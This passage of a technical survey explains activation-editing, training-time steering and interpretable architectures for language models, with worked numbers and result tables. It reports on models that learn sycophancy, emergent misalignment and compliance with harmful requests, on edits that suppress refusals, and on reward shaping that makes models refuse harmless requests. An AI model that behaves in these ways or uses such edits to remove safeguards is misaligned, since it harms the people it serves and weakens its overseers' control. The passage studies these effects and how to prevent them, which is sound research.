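With λ = 2, b falls to 0.4, so the word still has some influence, but much less. Liu and Avci (2019) used this kind of penalty on toxic-comment classifiers and reported less bias around identity terms without a loss of accuracy on the original task. Erion and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to other expectations about attributions, such as smoothness across an image.

Whether accuracy improves depends on the test data. Suppose the forbidden word is the only clue in 10% of comments and points to the right label in 80% of those. A classifier that ignores the word has to guess on these comments, so it gets 50% of them right and loses 3 points of overall accuracy. If the word points to the right label only 20% of the time in new data, ignoring it gains 3 points instead. Ross and colleagues found an improvement with images of digits. A grey patch revealed the digit in training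 but was random at test time, and penalising attributions to the patch recovered most of the accuracy that the ordinary network lost.

The shortcut in that experiment was obvious, and its location was known. With real text, someone has to list the forbidden words or mark them in each example, and the classifier may switch to unlisted related words. The penalty also misses any influence that the attribution method misses. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients assigned zero attribution to x₂, so a penalty on x₂ would have no effect. A more direct check is to replace the forbidden words in new comments and see whether the classifier's answers change.

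## Editing activations in large language models, at run time and during fine-tuning

Researchers calculated the edits for inference-time intervention from average activations. They can also learn an edit by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen and training only a small function that changes some of the activations.

### From a swap to a learned edit

*ReFT* (2024), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, introduced a method of this kind called LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning. LoReFT is based directly on the swap used in distributed alignment search (DAS).

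Let h be the base input's vector and s the source input's, and let the rows of R be just the directions to swap, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Rh gives the values of h along those directions, and the DAS swap is

h ← h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

LoReFT has no source input. It replaces Rs with a target computed from h itself, using a learned matrix W and a learned vector b:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

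Suppose h = (2, 1) and there is only one direction, R = (0.6, 0.8). The value of h along R is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A source of (5, 0) has a value of 3 along R, so the swap adds 1 in that direction. For LoReFT, let W = (0.5, −1) and b = 4. The target is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 4 = 4, so LoReFT adds 2:

| Edit | Value along R | Value perpendicular to R | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | (2, 1) |
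| Swap with the source | 3 | −1 | (2.6, 1.8) |
| LoReFT | 4 | −1 | (3.2, 2.6) |

Both edits leave the perpendicular value alone. For a different h, LoReFT would compute a different target.

Two simpler edits are special cases of LoReFT. If W equals R, the terms Wh and Rh cancel, and LoReFT adds the same vector, known as a steering vector, to every input. If W and b are both zero, LoReFT removes the part of the representation that lies in the subspace spanned by R's rows, as the projections used for concept erasure do.

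Unlike DAS, which needs a high-level model to predict the output after each swap, LoReFT needs only examples of a task with the right answers. Gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to make those answers more likely. This requires no hypothesis about how the language model does the task, but a successful edit doesn't reveal how the model does it.

### Fewer parameters than LoRA

To fine-tune large models with little compute, developers usually use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small update to add to them. LoReFT can have far fewer parameters. In LLaMA-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so an edit with eight directions has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 65,544 parameters. One such edit in each of the 32 layers comes to about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031% of the model, while the LoRA update in the comparison had 0.826%.

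The table gives some of the 2024 results. The scores are average accuracies, except for instruction-following, where the score is the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4 rated better than those of an older OpenAI model.

| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT | LoRA's parameters as a multiple of LoReFT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 27 |
| Commonsense questions | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 27 |
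| Arithmetic problems | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic problems | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 27 |
| Instruction-following | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 32 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 16 |

LoReFT did best on commonsense questions, though its lead over DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, was smaller. DoRA scored 78.1 on LLaMA-7B and 85.2 on Llama-3 8B. On instruction-following, LoReFT still scored 81.9 after training on only 1,000 examples. The LoRA scores came from earlier papers, so they don't show what LoRA could have achieved with the same tuning. *ReFT* points out that many such papers tune their methods on the test set, which would have favoured LoRA.

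Arithmetic was the clear exception. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA-7B solved 37.5% when fine-tuned with LoRA and 26.0% with LoReFT. The model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, but LoReFT edits only a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt. The researchers suggest that LoReFT does poorly here because the edit's influence weakens as the answer gets longer and because the problems are harder.

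LoReFT trains few parameters, but it adds a separate step when the model runs. This step is small and doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. A LoRA update adds no work at run time once developers merge it into the model's weights.

*ReFT* presents the method as one way interpretability research can help improve models. The formula came from the swap, but the results don't show that R picks out a variable the model was already using. The researchers suggest that LoReFT may create new causal pathways or change the strength of existing ones. A new pathway, like the one through unit L4 in the modified addition network, is a problem for someone explaining the model but may not matter to a developer who only wants better answers.

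Later work has mostly evaluated LoReFT as a steering method. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls a version with four directions a competitive baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but notes that this family of methods needs at least twice as many parameters as a steering vector. *HEFT* (2025) names interference between learned skills as an open problem. Neither paper establishes whether LoReFT would still beat LoRA on current models.

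### Concepts that don't follow a straight line

LoReFT and DAS both assume that the concepts they edit lie along straight directions, but language models seem to represent some concepts in other shapes. For instance, researchers have found that models can represent the days of the week as a circle.

Suppose a model places four items on a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a researcher wants to move each item to the next. Adding (−1, 1) takes (1, 0) to (0, 1). But adding it again gives (−1, 2), which isn't on the circle. If the researcher converts the vector to an angle and a radius, adds 90° to the angle and converts back, the edit works for all four.

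The learned coordinates in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* generalise this idea. If f is the invertible function that produces them, the edit is

h ← f⁻¹(f(h) + change)

If f is a rotation, this is an ordinary linear edit. Some features, such as refusal, don't correspond to any particular output word, so the swaps used to train f have no obvious target output. The method therefore trains f to move activations in later layers towards their usual values on inputs that have the feature.

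The method was tested on only one task, suppressing refusals in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. It did about as well as linear edits while making a much smaller change at a single position. A linear function trained the same way had almost no effect, so the method's extra flexibility mattered.

Flexibility also makes the result harder to interpret, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a sufficiently complex alignment can do the computation itself. The learned function worked well only in the middle layers, which is some evidence that it relied on something the model represents there. Testing a model with random weights would have been a more direct check, but the experiments did not include one.

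### Removing a direction, or adding it

All these edits have to stay in place while the model is in use. Developers can also edit activations while training the weights, to influence what the model learns, and remove the edit afterwards.

This is useful because fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developers intended. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment.

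In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) identified directions that represent unwanted concepts and projected them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to fit the training examples without them. They reported that this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the fine-tuning task.

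In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) calculated a vector for a trait such as sycophancy by subtracting the average activations of responses without the trait from those of responses with it. They then added this vector to the model's activations while fine-tuning it on data that would otherwise have taught it the trait, a method they call preventative steering. They reported that the finished model showed less of the trait, and that its general abilities suffered less than when they steered against the trait after training.

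Adding a steering vector for a trait during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning that trait. Suppose a model's trait score is 0, but a score of 2 would best fit the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the score is 2. If the developer adds a steering vector that raises the score to 2, the examples already fit, and changing the weights would not improve the fit. The score returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector after training.

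Ablation blocks one way of reaching a score of 2, but fitting the training examples still requires that score. Training may therefore produce it another way, for instance through a related direction that the researchers missed. Preventative steering avoids this risk if the vector has the right strength. If the vector adds 3 instead of 2, training will push the model's own score down to −1.

### Four ways to explain a trait away

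*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares training-time steering with other ways of preventing a model from learning something. It examines preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen responses may differ from the rejected ones in ways that nobody meant to reward, such as using more bold text.

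If training maximises a reward r while keeping the model close to its starting point, the best possible result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and π* is the new probability. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two equally good answers, but the one with bold text gets 1 more point of reward. With β = 1, training makes that answer e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, raising its probability from 50% to 73%.

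Developers can stop a model from learning to use bold text in several ways. They can subtract a score for bold text from the reward (reward shaping) or remove the pairs or words that teach it (data filtering). They can also add an instruction to use bold text during training and drop it afterwards (inoculation prompting), so that the model doesn't need to learn to use bold text unprompted. A fourth option is to steer the model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues describe all four as ways of "explaining away" a concept.

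The researchers first tested these methods on traits they had introduced themselves. They rewrote about 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to make the model formal, cheerful, overconfident, unwilling to take sides, or inclined to mention goblins. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to standard test questions. Steering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting substantially reduced the traits. Removing individual words worked less reliably for traits that affect a whole response, such as overconfidence.

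### Steering compared with changing the reward

The results were different for a naturally occurring problem. Preference training on a widely used public dataset made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, because compliance was preferred over refusal in some of the dataset's pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to reverse this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They calculated a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then used a frozen copy of the model, made before preference training, to score every response in the training data by how far its activations extended along this direction.

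For reward shaping, they added the scores to the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Δ measures how much more the model has come to favour the chosen response over the rejected one since training began. s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, σ is the logistic function, and λ is negative. At the start of training, Δ is 0. If the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, s⁺ − s⁻ might be −1, so with λ = −2 the added term is 2. The pair's influence on training is then proportional to 1 − σ(2) ≈ 0.12, compared with 0.5 without the added term. If the chosen response is the refusal instead, this factor rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that favour compliance and more from those that favour refusal.

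For steering, they selected the pairs in which the chosen response's refusal score most exceeded the rejected one's. While the model processed those chosen responses, they pushed its activations away from refusal. They reasoned that the model would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse in order to overcome the push. They also tried filtering out pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

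In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful responses on safety tests (lower is better), and the second is the percentage of harmless requests the model answered (higher is better).

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.7 / 88.8 | 12.0 / 89.6 | 9.0 / 90.0 | 7.4 / 88.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 98.8 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 19.7 / 97.6 |
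| DPO with steering | 5.9 / 82.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 |
| DPO with filtering | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 | 1.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 96.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Steering nearly matched reward shaping on Llama, but on the other three models it prevented fewer harmful responses than either alternative. A lack of tuning doesn't explain the result for OLMo 3 7B, because the researchers tried twelve settings for steering and four for reward shaping. They tried just one or two steering settings on the larger models, so those results are less certain.

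None of the methods changed average accuracy on general tests by more than about one percentage point compared with ordinary DPO. However, reward shaping made some models refuse more harmless requests. The share of these requests that OLMo 3 7B answered fell from 98.0% to 80.4%. Filtering reduced harmful responses less than reward shaping did, but the model still answered 93.2% of harmless requests, so a developer might reasonably prefer it.

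### Training the model to ignore the push

Bhalla and colleagues also tested how the trained models responded to steering along the refusal direction. Pushing activations away from refusal normally makes a model comply more often, but this had less effect on models trained with steering.

One possible explanation was that the model now represented refusal along a different direction, so the researchers calculated a new refusal direction from each trained model and tested that too. The new direction was also less effective than usual, but by a smaller margin. Reward shaping and filtering left the original direction about as effective as before.

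A toy model shows how this could happen. Let the refusal score be km + w, where m is the push from steering, k is how strongly the model responds to the push, and w is its own tendency to refuse. At first, k = 1 and w = 0. Suppose the chosen response is a refusal that calls for a score of 2, and the researcher sets m to −2. The score is −2, which is 4 too low. With a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives

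k = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) × (−2) = 0.2

w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4

The model has mostly learned to ignore the push, which doesn't help once the researcher stops steering, because only w matters then. Preventative steering avoids this problem in the toy model. If the examples have a target score of 2 for an unwanted trait and the researcher sets m to 2, the error is zero, so neither k nor w changes.

Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their results differed from those in *Persona Vectors*. Chen and colleagues steered in the direction the data was already pushing the model, while the refusal experiment steered against it. To test this explanation, Bhalla and colleagues moved the steering to the rejected responses, where the data was training the model not to refuse. If steering already makes a rejected refusal unlikely, training should need to change the model less to make it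 unlikely. (The paper describes this steering as positive in the text but lists a negative strength in the results, as this reasoning requires.) On Tulu, harmful responses fell to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the original version, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests.

The planted traits also fit this explanation, since steering towards them during training helped prevent them. But the explanation is incomplete, because the revised steering still left more harmful responses on Tulu than filtering or reward shaping did.

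The two studies also used different tests. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on data chosen to bring out particular traits, so the vector had a strong and fairly uniform training pressure to replace. The other study used preference data, which teaches many things at once, and only some of the pairs concern refusal. Chen and colleagues' comparison with steering after training also shows only that preventative steering is the better of the two, so reward shaping could still be better than both.

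### When one direction covers several traits

Reward shaping also has limits. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop Llama from learning one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis. With every method, targeting one kind usually reduced the others as well. Many of the directions seem to have represented formatting in general. Features from a sparse autoencoder were more specific, but they also reduced the targeted formatting less.

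The methods also worked poorly on behaviours that appeared only in narrow contexts. Preference training had made Llama more sycophantic about physics, better at recognising questions from standard benchmarks, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, and more likely to invent links to resources on sensitive subjects. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

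For sycophancy more broadly, stronger reward shaping only returned the model to its level of sycophancy before preference training, which was already high. Strengthening it further reduced the model's accuracy without making it less sycophantic. Interventions on the training signal can't do much about a trait that the training data barely affects.

### A causal hypothesis or a direction that works

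Interchange intervention training needs a hypothesis detailed enough to predict the output after every swap. The methods for large models ask for less:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | Task examples with answers | Some edit along a few directions improves the answers |
| Non-linear intervention | Inputs with and without a feature, and a position | Some edit to one learned coordinate produces the feature |
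| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Directions for unwanted concepts | The unwanted learning depends on those directions |
| Preventative steering | Responses with and without a trait | Adding the direction produces the trait |
| Reward shaping | A score for the trait | The score detects the trait in the training data |

Concept ablation comes closest to needing a causal hypothesis, because the researcher has to identify the concepts through which the unwanted behaviour would develop. Ablation may fail if training can produce the behaviour through other concepts. The researcher has to say which directions matter, but doesn't need a model of how they combine to produce an answer.

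Preventative steering needs a direction with a causal effect, which a researcher can check by adding the direction to the activations and reading the responses. The method can work even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the trait. With LoReFT and non-linear interventions, the researcher doesn't have to supply a direction, because training searches for an effective edit.

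Reward shaping doesn't require the direction to have any effect on the model's output. In the refusal experiment, the direction only scored existing responses, as a probe does. Gradient descent on the modified loss could then produce the right behaviour through any change to the weights. A developer could therefore use a probe whose direction is useless for editing, like the one for birth years in Llama, as long as it stayed accurate on the training data.

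## Building semantic structure into the architecture

Reward shaping and interchange intervention training (IIT) both change a model through its loss. Researchers can also build structure into the network itself, giving it a fixed place for a phrase's meaning, a grammatical link or a concept before training starts. The model must still learn a useful representation there during training, and the rest of the network may not use it.

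### One vector for each phrase

Tree-structured networks follow the idea of compositionality most literally. Given the parse of "Sandy loves the puppy", such a network combines the vectors for "the" and "puppy", then combines the result with "loves", and finally adds "Sandy". In a simple version, the vector p for a phrase depends only on the vectors a and b of its two parts:

p = tanh(W₁a + W₂b + c)

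The network learns W₁, W₂ and c and reuses them at every step, so "the puppy" gets the same vector in every sentence. Tanh keeps each number in the vector between −1 and 1. Richard Socher and colleagues, including Potts, used networks of this family in 2013 to predict the sentiment of film reviews.

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) tested two tree networks on MQNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs about bakers and stale bread. The plain tree network turns each sentence into a vector and then compares the two vectors. The joint tree network compares matching phrases and works upwards through both sentences at once, like the natural-logic program that labels the dataset. Its architecture fixed which phrases it compared, but it had to learn how to combine the results.

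Potts and his co-authors later compared these networks with an LSTM and BERT:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 88.04 | 53.99 |
| Plain tree | 67.01 | 53.73 |
| Joint tree | 99.65 | 80.21 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 99.42 | 46.32 |
| BERT | 99.99 | 88.50 |

The plain tree did no better on the test than a network that ignores word order, and it couldn't fit the training data well. Building each sentence's phrase structure into the network was evidently not enough. The joint tree's 26-point advantage seems to come from comparing matching phrases before the network compresses each sentence into a single vector.

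BERT has none of this structure and still beat the joint tree, but only after pretraining on a large amount of ordinary text. Without pretraining, it scored 49.1%. Among networks trained only on MQNLI, then, the right structure helped a great deal.

What BERT gained from pretraining is less clear. Different nouns in MQNLI always count as unrelated, so knowing that bread is a kind of food doesn't help. BERT may instead have learned how to match words across sentences and group them into phrases. Giving the joint tree BERT's representations as inputs would help separate the effects of structure and pretraining.

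The joint tree also requires the two sentences to match position by position. MQNLI ensures this with empty placeholders, for example where only one sentence has an adjective, but ordinary sentence pairs rarely line up this way. IIT used the loss to give BERT a similar structure and brought its accuracy close to 100%, and BERT could still process any sentence.

### An attention head that follows the parse

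Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018) built in much less structure in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*. Their network labels who did what to whom, and they trained one of its attention heads to attend from each word to its syntactic parent, the word it depends on. In "the puppy barks", the head should attend from "puppy" to "barks".

A head's attention weights for a word add up to 1, so the researchers could treat them as probabilities:

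P(word q is the parent of word t) = A(t, q)

The loss includes −log A(t, q), where q is the correct parent of token t. If the head gives "barks", the correct parent, a weight of 0.8, this term is about 0.22, and if the weight is 0.1, it is about 2.3. The loss has no such term for the other heads.

During training, later layers receive the correct parse even when the attention head gets it wrong. At test time, they receive the head's own parse unless the researcher replaces its attention weights with a parse from another program. The table gives F1 scores on news and on text from other sources. A word's GloVe vector is the same in every context, while its ELMo vector comes from a pretrained language model and depends on the sentence.

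| Network | News, GloVe | Other text, GloVe | News, ELMo | Other text, ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single model | 82.5 | 70.8 | 86.0 | 76.1 |
| New network without syntax | 83.72 | 71.51 | 86.09 | 76.35 |
| With its own parses | 83.61 | 71.91 | 86.55 | 78.05 |
| With another program's parses | 84.99 | 74.66 | 86.90 | 78.25 |

Strubell and colleagues report a gain of 2.5 points on news text with GloVe embeddings. Almost half of it came from improvements unrelated to syntax, and the rest from parses produced by a separate parser. The network's own parses made no real difference.

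Pretraining also complicates this comparison, because the outside parser used ELMo. Its parses gave the network information from a pretrained language model that it otherwise lacked. When the network also used ELMo, the outside parses added only 0.35 points on news and 0.2 on non-news text. The best evidence for the trained head is that, with ELMo, the network's own parses added 1.7 points on non-news text.

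Later layers use the parse. With GloVe embeddings, replacing the network's own parses with correct ones raised F1 on the development data from 82.24 to 86.81.

### Sixteen vectors for each word

Other researchers have designed networks mainly to make representations easier to edit. In an ordinary transformer, an edit to the vector for "nurse" passes through many layers, and its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, tried to make the effect predictable by giving every word 16 "sense vectors" that don't depend on context.

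To predict the next word at position i, a Backpack adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of word j. A transformer computes the non-negative weights α from the sentence. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its vector with oᵢ, so each sense vector contributes separately to the score.

Suppose that, for the prompt "My nurse said that", sense 10 of "nurse" scores "she" 2 points higher than "he" and has a weight of 0.5, while the other senses together contribute 0.5 to the difference. The total difference is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which makes "she" e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as "he". Setting sense 10 to zero lowers the ratio to e^0.5 ≈ 1.6. In another sentence, sense 10 might have a weight of 0.2 and contribute only 0.4, but it can never raise the score of "he" relative to "she".

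Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 carried gender stereotypes for many professions. On simple prompts with one profession each, the Backpack's more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", was on average 4.34 times as likely as the other. Removing sense 10 from the profession reduced this ratio to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each profession reduced it to 2.16. In a comparable transformer, removing a gender direction from the profession's input vector reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. This was a weak baseline because later layers can reintroduce the bias, and methods such as LEACE can edit those layers too. The Backpack was also less biased before the edit, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

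A Backpack needed more parameters to match a transformer's perplexity. With 170 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 20.1, against 20.2 for a transformer with 124 million. The Backpack was better at predicting words that depend on distant context (37.5% accuracy against 34.9%) but worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (76.3 against 81.9). Hewitt and colleagues didn't train larger Backpacks and say it is uncertain whether the design would scale.

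For a semanticist, the Backpack's structure is awkwardly placed, because it has editable vectors for "the" and "puppy" but none for "the puppy". An ordinary transformer computes the weights on these vectors, and anything that depends on how words combine has to go through those weights. A developer could easily change what "mean" contributes to a prediction, but changing how the model processes "a mean apple pie" would be much harder.

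### A unit for each concept

A concept-bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit stands for a concept a person can name. Researchers first used the design for images, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to language models.

Their text classifiers base every decision on a weighted sum of concept units, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. On four datasets, these classifiers came within about half a point of ordinary fine-tuning or slightly exceeded it. When the researchers switched off "overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and another model judged that 79% of them complained about the price.

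However, the units may not mean quite what their names suggest. Sun and colleagues generated the concept labels automatically, then set a concept's label to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the review. "Amazing flavours" would therefore be marked absent from a negative review that praised the lobster. This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it also meant that the concept units were trained partly on the review's overall verdict.

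Generating text is harder because no short list of concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of ordinary units beside the concept layer in Llama-3 8B. The ordinary units could encode the same concepts, which would let the model bypass the concept layer. To prevent this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the ordinary units, and trained those units to make the classifier fail.

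To steer the model, they set the chosen concept unit to 100 and the others to 0. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the resulting text was about that concept. In the table, "with" and "without" mean with and without the training against the linear classifier.

| Dataset | Concept detected, with / without (%) | Steering succeeded, with / without (%) | Perplexity of generated text, concept model / ordinary fine-tuning |
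|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.4 / 96.8 | 82 / 57 | 116.2 / 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6 / 98.3 | 95 / 69 | 13.0 / 6.6 |
| AG News | 94.4 / 94.2 | 85 / 52 | 18.3 / 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 / 99.3 | 76 / 21 | 37.6 / 41.5 |

The concept units detected the concepts equally well with or without the extra training, but without it they were much less useful for steering, presumably because the model relied on copies of the concepts in the ordinary units.

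Sun and colleagues describe the generated text as similar in quality to that of the ordinary model. But its perplexity under another language model was higher on three of the four datasets, and about twice as high on Yelp. The experiments also used only the few concepts that each dataset already had as categories.

Steering gets harder when several attributes have to change together. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, trained models to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, and represented each attribute with several numbers instead of one unit. When they adjusted those numbers until the model's own concept classifiers detected the right attributes, the generated reviews had those attributes only 41% to 47% of the time, where chance would give 42.5%. The adjusted numbers lay three to seven times further from the training examples than numbers that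 worked.

Bing and Shao instead trained a small network to predict the average numbers for each combination of attributes. With the same models, accuracy rose to between 55% and 76%, even though the test used a combination absent from training. They tested only one such combination here, but report the same ordering when half of the combinations were new. Editing with an accurate classifier worked poorly, as it did with the birth-year probe in Llama.

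These designs also require a list of concepts, which limits them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) avoids this requirement by letting the network learn its own concepts at several layers, but someone then has to work out what each one means.

### Separate streams for attention and feed-forward layers

In a transformer, each attention layer and each feed-forward layer adds its output to the same running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divide this total into two parts:

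x = xₜ + xₑ

Only attention can change the token stream xₜ, which starts as the input word vectors, and only the feed-forward layers can change the context stream xₑ, which starts at zero. Both kinds of layer can still read the sum of the two streams, but a researcher can see what each kind contributed.

Kerce and Fox also restrict how attention heads exchange information. Ordinary heads mix information through a matrix that would have 516 × 516 = 266,256 weights in their network. In the version they recommend, a single number controls how much one head passes to another, so six heads need only 6 × 6 = 36 numbers.

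The design lets a researcher remove either stream during a run. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Kerce and Fox take this to confirm that the streams have separate functions. The results show that the model depends more on the token stream, but not that the two streams hold different kinds of information, since the token stream contains the input words and removing it would do serious damage either way.

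Kerce and Fox report that their recommended version has 2.5% higher loss than a baseline that already had two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. The two experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths, so these figures can't simply be added, but the total increase over a single-stream model is probably nearer 6%. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on school materials, and Kerce and Fox acknowledge that such orderly text probably makes interpretable structure easier to learn.

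### Did the design come from a trained model?

The tree networks came from the idea in linguistic theory that phrases get their meaning from their parts, which didn't depend on looking inside a trained network. Backpacks and concept bottlenecks came more from a practical wish for models that are easy to edit.

Strubell and colleagues' attention head draws partly on linguistics, the source of the parse, and partly on earlier analysis of a trained network's errors. Earlier researchers had found that many of these errors involved syntax, such as attaching a prepositional phrase to the wrong word, and that supplying correct parses helped. A finding about a trained model thus led to a change in design, although it came from studying the model's answers rather than its representations.

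The Dual-Stream Transformer comes closest of these designs to being derived from internal analysis. Kerce and Fox draw on studies of circuits in trained transformers, which describe the residual stream as a shared channel, and on evidence that models can compensate for an intervention by using other components. Their design increased the loss, but they found more specialised heads when heads couldn't mix. One head attended to the right earlier mention of a person or thing in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the ordinary version. They haven't shown that this specialisation makes it easier to find a complete circuit or correct a mistake.

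So there is very little evidence that internal analysis can lead to a better architecture. None of these studies takes a representation found inside a trained model, builds it into a new network and shows that the new network is more accurate than an otherwise identical network without it.

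## Shared tests of the methods, and whether finding a cause tells you where to edit

Researchers usually test a new method on tasks they chose themselves, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks that test many methods on the same models and data. The methods rank differently across benchmarks, mainly because each one measures something different.

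### One author or several

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares ways of finding the direction that carries a grammatical feature. It adapts 28 of its 29 tasks from an existing set of psycholinguistic tests. Each task has pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and need different continuations. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

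Each method supplies one direction, and the researchers swap activations along it from one sentence to the other. The swap works the same way for every method, so only the choice of direction can affect the score:

log [ p(is)/p(are) before the swap × p(are)/p(is) after the swap ]

If "is" was 8 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 4 times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is log(8 × 4) ≈ 3.5. A swap with no effect scores 0.

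They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are the averages over all tasks for two of the sizes:

| Direction | Effect, 70M | Selectivity, 70M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
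| First principal component | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every model size. But DAS learns its direction from the model's outputs, so it might find a direction that forces the right word without carrying the grammatical feature. To check this, the researchers adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced "is" and "are" with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" and trained DAS to make the model produce them. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the arbitrary task.

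By this measure, DAS no longer led, and the probe was more selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues conclude that DAS has much of its advantage because it is trained using the model's outputs. DAS even found effects in an untrained model.

Linear discriminant analysis did little better than chance, although it uses the same labels as the probe. It multiplies the difference between the class averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives large weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. That is probably the same problem that ruined the unpenalized birth-year probe.

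The benchmark can also help semanticists study how a model processes negation. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" needs "some". In the fully trained one-billion-parameter model, information about the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has", and finally to "landed", where the model uses it to predict the next word. Early in training, at step 1,000, the information moved directly from "No" to "landed". It also passed through "has" by step 2,000 and through "that" by step 3,000.

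### Moving Paris to Asia

A swap can have the intended effect and also change things it shouldn't. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures both, using a dataset of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entry has several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent.

Suppose a researcher copies the feature for "continent" from the model's representation of Tokyo into its representation of Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute whose answer changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes whose answer stays the same. The final score is their average.

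The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on entities and prompts that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
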